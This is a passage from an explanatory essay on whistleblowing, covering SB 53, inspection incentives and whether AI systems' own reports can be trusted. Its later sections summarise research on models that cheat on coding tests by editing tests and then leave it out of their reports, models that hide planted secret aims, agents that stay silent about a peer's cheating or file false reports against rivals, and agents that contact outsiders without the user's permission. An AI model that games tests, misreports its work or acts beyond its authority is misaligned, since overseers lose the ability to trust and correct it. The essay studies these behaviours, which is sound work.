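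SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates and brief the board every quarter. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that a company can probably work out who used the channel, especially if few people have access, and that the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying. The law also does not require the attorney general to keep the person's identity confidential, although the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

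California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, about half a percent of the value of the shares Kokotajlo risked. An employee can also sue, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that ambiguities in the law will make lawsuits slow and expensive. SB 53 does not mention the loss of shares.

### The case for narrower protection

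AI companies told California's legislators that broad protection could expose trade secrets and damage their reputations. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people could lead many more people to treat companies unfairly. Bommasani and colleagues add that covering contractors may require new reporting channels, and that careless disclosures could help someone attack an AI system.

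These are good reasons to be cautious about protecting public disclosures, but they are weaker when an employee reports confidentially to a regulator that can keep secrets. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosures, even when a danger is imminent.

False claims are a harder problem. An investigator can check whether a company sent a required notice, but may never find out whether a model would have caused a disaster. An employee who expects to lose her job could invent a danger that nobody can disprove. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, protected employees similarly accused innocent employers.

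Limiting protection to safety staff should make the average report better informed, but it leaves out an engineer who happens to see a hidden result. Protection could instead cover anyone who reports something she has seen, such as an altered test score or an ignored warning, and the regulator would judge how dangerous it is. The regulator could then check the facts even when experts disagreed about the risk.

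### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Little data exists on AI whistleblowers, so Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and other sources. Where they could not establish a fact, they gave a range.

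| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they exposed | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| First reported the problem internally | 50% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their careers | 43–57% |

The sample contains only successful whistleblowers, so it cannot show how often people who report wrongdoing are right, or how far a grudge should lower a regulator's confidence in a report. At least a third of these whistleblowers had a grudge, so having one does not prove that a report is false. But to calculate a likelihood ratio, the regulator would also need to know how common grudges are among people whose reports turn out to be wrong.

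The figures for retaliation are uncertain for similar reasons. They may be too high because a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy, or too low because people who expected the worst treatment never spoke up. Even if the lists were representative, 17 cases of retaliation among 30 people would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is small and biased towards famous cases, and think this probably explains why so few people in it sought anonymity.

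Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, at a rate at least as high as the SEC's. For this to work, fines would have to be much larger than those in California's SB 53. Even at the SEC's top rate of 30%, SB 53's maximum fine would bring a whistleblower only $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Beri and Baker also suggest an advice service for employees who are unsure whether they have enough evidence, which could be useful when the danger is uncertain.

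### Five people and one test result

Suppose five people at an AI company know that it has hidden a test result showing that its new model is dangerous. The regulator promises never to reveal who reports to it, but it inspects companies only after complaints. When inspectors arrive and ask for the result, the company knows that one of the five has talked.

If the company has no other clues, it will suspect each of the five people with a probability of 20%. But one of them may already have complained to her manager, as half of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers first did. If the company thinks she is six times as likely to have talked as each of the others, it will be 60% sure that she did. Narrow legal protection can also give a reporter away. If only two of the five are covered employees, and the others would never take the risk of reporting without protection, the company has two suspects.

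The company can threaten to dismiss the whole team if anyone reports, so it does not need to identify the reporter. Suppose each of the team's five members would lose $1 million in shares if dismissed and values exposing the result at $400,000. The threat will then keep all five quiet at no cost to the company, despite the regulator's promise of confidentiality.

Random inspections can change this, as they did in the model of the official and his clerk. Suppose the company loses $20 million if inspectors find the result, and dismissing the team would cost it another $100 million in delays. The regulator inspects half of the reported companies. The table shows the company's expected losses, assuming that inspectors always find the result and that somebody reports it unless the company threatens the team.

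| Inspections without a complaint | Company lets the team speak | Company threatens to dismiss the team | Company threatens only to cancel their shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| 10% of companies | $10 million | $12 million | $2 million |

If inspections are random, the company will sometimes have to dismiss five loyal employees to keep its word, so it is better off letting them speak. This protection may be strong in AI, where skilled staff are expensive to replace. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta offered several of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

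The last column shows that if the company can cancel shares at no cost to itself, and nobody resigns in protest, random inspections no longer make the threat expensive. Banning the cancellation of shares that employees have already earned would therefore make the inspections more effective.

The regulator must also ask for the same records on every visit. If it normally examines a broad sample of tests but asks for a concealed test by name after a complaint, the company will know that somebody reported it. Privacy methods that hide why the regulator chose a company cannot prevent this.

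### Private meetings for everyone

Staff reports might also help countries check whether their rivals are keeping an international agreement on AI. For example, countries might agree to test powerful models for their usefulness in building weapons before releasing them widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programmes as one of six ways to detect cheating, alongside interviews with staff, spying and three technical methods.

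A government can do more than an employer to silence people. It may film them at work or tamper with their computers, so even encrypted messages may not be safe. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employees in relevant jobs regularly visit a building controlled by the inspectors. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that whistleblowers would not stand out.

During the visit, an employee could use a screen hidden from both sides' representatives to read her employer's official declarations about her own work. She might then notice a false statement even if she had never suspected cheating. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree beforehand on what employees could discuss.

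The visit itself reveals nothing, because everyone goes whether or not they have something to report. But if the inspectors search only the reported sites, their searches will expose whoever reported them. The inspectors therefore need to combine the meetings with routine inspections. A national regulator could do the same with a developer's employees and contractors.

How much the inspectors learn depends on how many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's model GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, nobody makes a false report, and the inspectors initially think there is a 50% chance of a violation.

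| People who would know of a violation | Chance that at least one reports it | Probability of a violation if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 49% |
| 85 | 57% | 30% |
| 287 | 94% | 5% |

Staff reports should be much better at exposing a large secret project than at exposing a single concealed test, because more people know about the project. An undeclared data centre, for example, needs builders, suppliers and maintenance workers as well as AI researchers. If only five people know about a concealed test, their silence is almost no evidence that the company is honest, so the regulator needs to examine the test records itself.

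The table assumes people decide independently, so it is too optimistic if a government can threaten all of them at once. A government could also restrict the project to a few loyal people, or send impostors to the meetings. Inspectors could look for impostors by checking publications and asking technical questions, but nobody has tested the full scheme against a determined state. Baker and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. They also expect that automation could reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, which would leave fewer witnesses.

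## When is an AI system's own report informative?

As AI systems take over work that people used to do, an AI system may be the only witness to what happened. It could report on its own conduct, on other AI systems, or on the people and companies that use it. In one way, such a witness is easier to assess than an employee. Researchers can put the same model through thousands of cases in which they already know the truth, and count its true and false reports. This gives them the likelihood ratio that a regulator can only guess at for a human witness. But the counts apply only to cases that resemble the tests, and a developer can change what a model reports by training it. (Words such as "admit" and "deny" describe a model's output here, not its state of mind.)

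### Training a model to confess

In 2025 OpenAI trained models to write a separate "confession" after their main answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which proposes an alternative method, reports that the reward for an honest confession did not depend on task performance, and that the trained models rarely failed to admit misbehaviour. Separating the two rewards lets a model confess to a shortcut without losing its reward for the task. Otherwise, training would teach it not to confess.

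In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level questions. The model gave a wrong answer in half of them. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the conversations mentioned secret aims.

The researchers then gave the model long tasks, such as booking flights for visitors to a conference. In some runs they also gave it a secret aim, such as using only one expensive airline, and told it to keep this confidential. Afterwards they asked whether it had a hidden objective. Before the training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to one. Its denials were uninformative because it gave the same answer whether or not it had a secret aim.

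After the training, the model admitted nearly all its secret aims and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret aims found with the share of admissions that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. These figures imply that it admitted about 97% of its secret aims, so an admission was roughly 100 times as likely when the model had a secret aim as when it had none. Under further questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training.

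Training a model to be honest about its answers to school questions also made it more honest about its secret aims. This effect largely disappeared when the model learned to admit errors that researchers had written for it, rather than errors it had learned to make itself. It also largely disappeared when the model was trained to call its answers to very hard questions wrong, even though it gave those answers consistently. This suggests that the training teaches a model to report what it treats as true, which may still be mistaken.

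The training also made the model less likely to follow its standing instructions when a user's request conflicted with them. It followed them 61% of the time, down from 72%. *Split Personality Training* avoids such side effects by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model works. Li and colleagues tried something similar by questioning a trained copy about an untrained model's work. The copy still did much better than the untrained model, but it recovered fewer details.

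### How a reward can spoil a report

Rewarding a model whenever it confesses can make its confessions less informative. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of its tasks, admits 60% of these breaches and falsely confesses in 1% of the other tasks. About 87% of its confessions are then true. After training with the new reward, the model might admit 95% of its breaches but also confess in half of the tasks where it broke no rule. The developer would see many more confessions, but only about 17% of them would be true.

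To avoid this, the developer has to reward only true confessions, and so needs to know the truth during training. If nobody can check a confession, the reward has to depend on something else, such as whether it convinces a grader. Training then favours convincing confessions over true ones.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied a flawed reward that models received for claiming, without proof, that a statement could be derived or that some code was correct, even if the claim was false. Models that were better at producing checkable proofs bluffed less. If this holds more widely, bluffing will be most common on the hardest tasks, which are probably also the ones where a regulator most needs to rely on the model's report.

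### Misconduct that nobody planted

The secret aims in Li and colleagues' test were written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to repeat them. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to aims that a model acquires in training, which it may be unable to put into words. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a related warning that what researchers find inside models with planted traits depends on how they trained those models.

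*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) examines misconduct that nobody had asked for. The researchers gave seven models short programming tasks in which one of five automatic tests contradicted the written specification. A model could follow the specification and report the conflict, or it could cheat by altering the test or fitting its code to the test. Software detected the cheating, so the researchers did not have to rely on the models' own reports.

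Two Claude models, made by Anthropic, never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 attempts. They noted the conflict in their written reasoning in 97% of these cases, but only 30% of their final reports explained it clearly. Developers acknowledge limits to what they can learn from a model's written reasoning, so the final report still matters.

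The last column of the table assumes that a model is as likely to have cheated as not, and that it never reports cheating when it has not cheated.

| Model | Attempts in which it cheated (of 120) | Cheating explained clearly | Cheating disclosed at least partly | Probability that it cheated if it discloses nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 100% | Close to 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 61% | 28% |
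| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 60% | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 59% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 14% | 46% |

If Kimi did not report cheating, that would be good evidence that it had not cheated, but the lack of a report from Gemini would be almost no evidence. A regulator therefore needs separate figures for each model, and probably for each new version.

Asking a model beforehand what it would do is even less useful. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest option in all 200 workplace dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of the programming attempts. Across the seven models, what they said they would do was almost unrelated to what they did.

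Clear instructions greatly reduced cheating. In a later set of 280 attempts, Ozer and Nti told the seven models that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, and none of them cheated.

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models a tool for reporting faulty tests. The models used it in 16% of attempts when they had only the tool, and in 26% when they also had a written policy against cheating. Cheating fell from 24% with neither measure to 5% with both. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the actual fault. However, every task that came with the tool had a fault, so the experiment could not show how often models would report sound tests as faulty.

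### Reports about other AI systems

A model can report another model's misconduct without incriminating itself, but it may still not do so. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put three copies of a model in a team with a fourth agent they controlled. In 140 teams, the fourth agent announced in the team chat that it had cheated on its own task. About 30% of the other agents mentioned this in their final report to the user. The two Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of cases, and the other five models in at most 20%. Telling the agents that a human auditor read the chat made little difference.

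GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message, so its silence was no evidence about the fourth agent. The 30% also cannot be turned into a likelihood ratio, because Ozer and colleagues did not count false accusations in the teams where the fourth agent was honest.

Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) did include cases with nothing to report in *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* They asked four models to look up facts on a simulated notice board, such as whether a booking was active. Some pages contained a message to another AI system, in plain text or a simple code. Harmful messages contained requests such as cancelling the booking and hiding the change. In half of the sessions, the user had asked to hear about messages addressed to other AI agents. The table shows how often the model mentioned such a message.

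| Message on the page | User had not asked | User had asked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, plain text | 2% | 91% |
| Harmful, plain text | 13% | 99% |
| Harmless, in code | 2% | 55% |
| Harmful, in code | 0% | 55% |
| None | 0% | 5% |

Asking produced many more true reports, but also all the false ones. When the user had asked, a report had a likelihood ratio of about 17 for a plain-text message and 10 for one in code. The true ratios may be higher, because these counts came from a simple rule, and none of the apparent false reports that two AI judges reviewed was confirmed by both. Safety filters stopped many of one model's sessions with coded messages. If those sessions had finished, the effect of asking about coded messages could have been from about 37 to 78 percentage points.

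Claude Sonnet 4.6 made all the unrequested reports. In 11 plain-text cases, another model's private notes showed that it had understood the message, yet it told the user nothing. An assistant's silence therefore does not prove that it missed the message.

False reports become more common when agents compete. In Ye and Steinhardt (2026), *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, agents played rival marketers, chatbot services or fishing companies, and could report each other for breaking the rules. At first, any report removed the accused agent from the game. The researchers had trained half of the agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the games. In the marketing and chatbot games, these agents filed many false reports, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

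In the fishing game, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. A rival who overfished left fewer fish for everyone, so even a selfish agent had a reason to report the real offenders. In the other two games, an agent gained from removing any rival, whether or not that rival had broken a rule. These agents behaved much like the human reporters with a stake in the outcome in the theory of cheap talk.

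As a remedy, Ye and Steinhardt kept a reliability score for each agent, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports. Their best scheme removed good agents half as often as the original rule while removing the same share of bad ones. But it relied on another model to judge which agents had broken the rules, and that model agreed with a more expensive judge about 81% to 89% of the time.

A model that judges reporters may also misjudge the honest ones. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gave models a verified record and asked whether a source of feedback was reliable. The models caught the dishonest sources but sometimes judged honest ones unreliable, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. They had to answer immediately and might have done better with time to reason.

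### Who may an AI system report to?

An assistant that handles a company's email may find signs of fraud. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built tests to measure how often models then contact someone outside the conversation without the user's permission. They counted messages to the company's own compliance team as well as to government agencies and journalists. Guey and colleagues note that the study also examined how a model's instructions, tools and task complexity affect this behaviour.

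Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, argue that this definition is too broad, and that an AI system should report wrongdoing only under agreed rules. Under their proposal, the system could report the organisation that makes or deploys it, but only through authorised channels. Reports would go first to the organisation's compliance office, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator. In urgent cases the system could skip the compliance office. Investigators would check that reliable records did not contradict the claim and replace the reporter's identity with a pseudonym.

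Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about users separately, as exceptions to confidentiality. They discuss a smart speaker that overhears a terrorist plot and a smart house that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. Few people would want the same rule for both cases. Slavkovik and colleagues favour very strong privacy at home, and say the law has not yet settled who is liable when a machine wrongly discloses information.

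Their proposal leaves a difficult problem when the accused is the company that made the AI system, because that company can monitor and retrain the reporter. It can silence a model by retraining it, whereas it would have to threaten or pay an employee, and might fail. A pseudonym doesn't protect the model when the company can retrain every copy. A model's silence about its own developer is therefore weak evidence that the developer has done nothing wrong. An accusation would be stronger evidence, as with the loyal deputy, unless an outsider had tricked the model into making it.

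### Ninety true alerts and a thousand false ones

Even a very accurate model would raise mostly false alarms if serious wrongdoing were rare. Suppose assistants handle a million sessions, of which 100 involve serious wrongdoing. The model raises an alert in 90% of those sessions and in 0.1% of the others. That gives 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about 8% of alerts are true. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 900, which means it multiplies the odds of wrongdoing by 900, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999.

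| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

The 1% rate of false admissions in Li and colleagues' test was low enough for an experiment in which half of the runs contained a secret aim, but it would be far too high here. Low rates are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 innocent sessions with no false alarms.

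An alert that is probably false can still justify a quick check. If human reviewers passed on 95% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true and 20 false alerts would remain, so 81% would be true. This is a good reason to send reports to a compliance office before a regulator. But when a report is about the company itself, its compliance office may be the least suitable group to decide whether to pass it on, and an independent auditor could do the first check instead.

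Manipulation could make the alerts less reliable. If a competitor sent forged invoices to 1,000 companies and the companies' AI assistants reported 90% of the forgeries, the share of true alerts would fall from 8% to under 5%. Each false alert could also expose an innocent person's private messages to investigators.

### Many copies, one witness

Running a model again is inexpensive, so a regulator might ask several copies to review each alert. If an independent reviewer with the same accuracy examined the 1,090 alerts, it would confirm 81 of the true ones and about one of the false ones, so nearly 99% of the confirmed alerts would be true.

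A second copy of the same model, given the same material, would tend to make the same mistakes. If it confirmed 99% of the true alerts and 90% of the false ones, 89 true and 900 false alerts would remain. The share of true alerts would rise only from about 8% to 9%, so the second opinion would add almost nothing.

Ozer and colleagues' experiment shows how alike copies can be. When the fourth agent said nothing, neither Claude model cheated in any of its 60 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash each cheated in all 60. Copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro differed more, with 78% cheating, but a single message from the fourth agent could shift them together. The share rose to 98% when that agent said it had cheated, and fell to 45% when it said it had reported the problem honestly. Running more copies measures a model's habits more precisely, but adds little evidence about what happened in a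 particular case.

Agreement between models should be better evidence when the models come from different developers, though they may still share some errors if they were trained on similar data. Ozer et al. used one model from OpenAI and one from xAI to judge whether agents had reported the cheating colleague. The two models agreed on 95% of the reports. A person then checked a fifth of the sample without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with the final verdict 94% of the time. The human check matters because both models could have made the same mistakes.

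Peer prediction, which rewards reporters for predicting each other's answers, faces the same difficulty, because a copy can predict another copy's answer from its own, whether or not the answer is true. In the earlier example, customers earned more if they all said "good" than if they were honest. Human customers would have to settle on always saying "good", while copies with the same training could all adopt that rule at once. If the payments were used as training rewards, training could push the copies towards it. Ye and Steinhardt add that classical incentive schemes assume rational agents, and that this assumption fails for language models.

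A regulator could make the answers more independent by using models from different developers and showing them different evidence, such as payment records to one and emails to another. She could also investigate a random sample of cases herself and reward the models for matching what she finds. Copies that always reported "no problem" would then miss the reward whenever she found a problem. If 10% of cases involved wrongdoing, 30 random investigations would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If wrongdoing were as rare as in the example of the million sessions, she would have to add cases she already knew involved wrongdoing, and the models must not be able to tell these from the rest.
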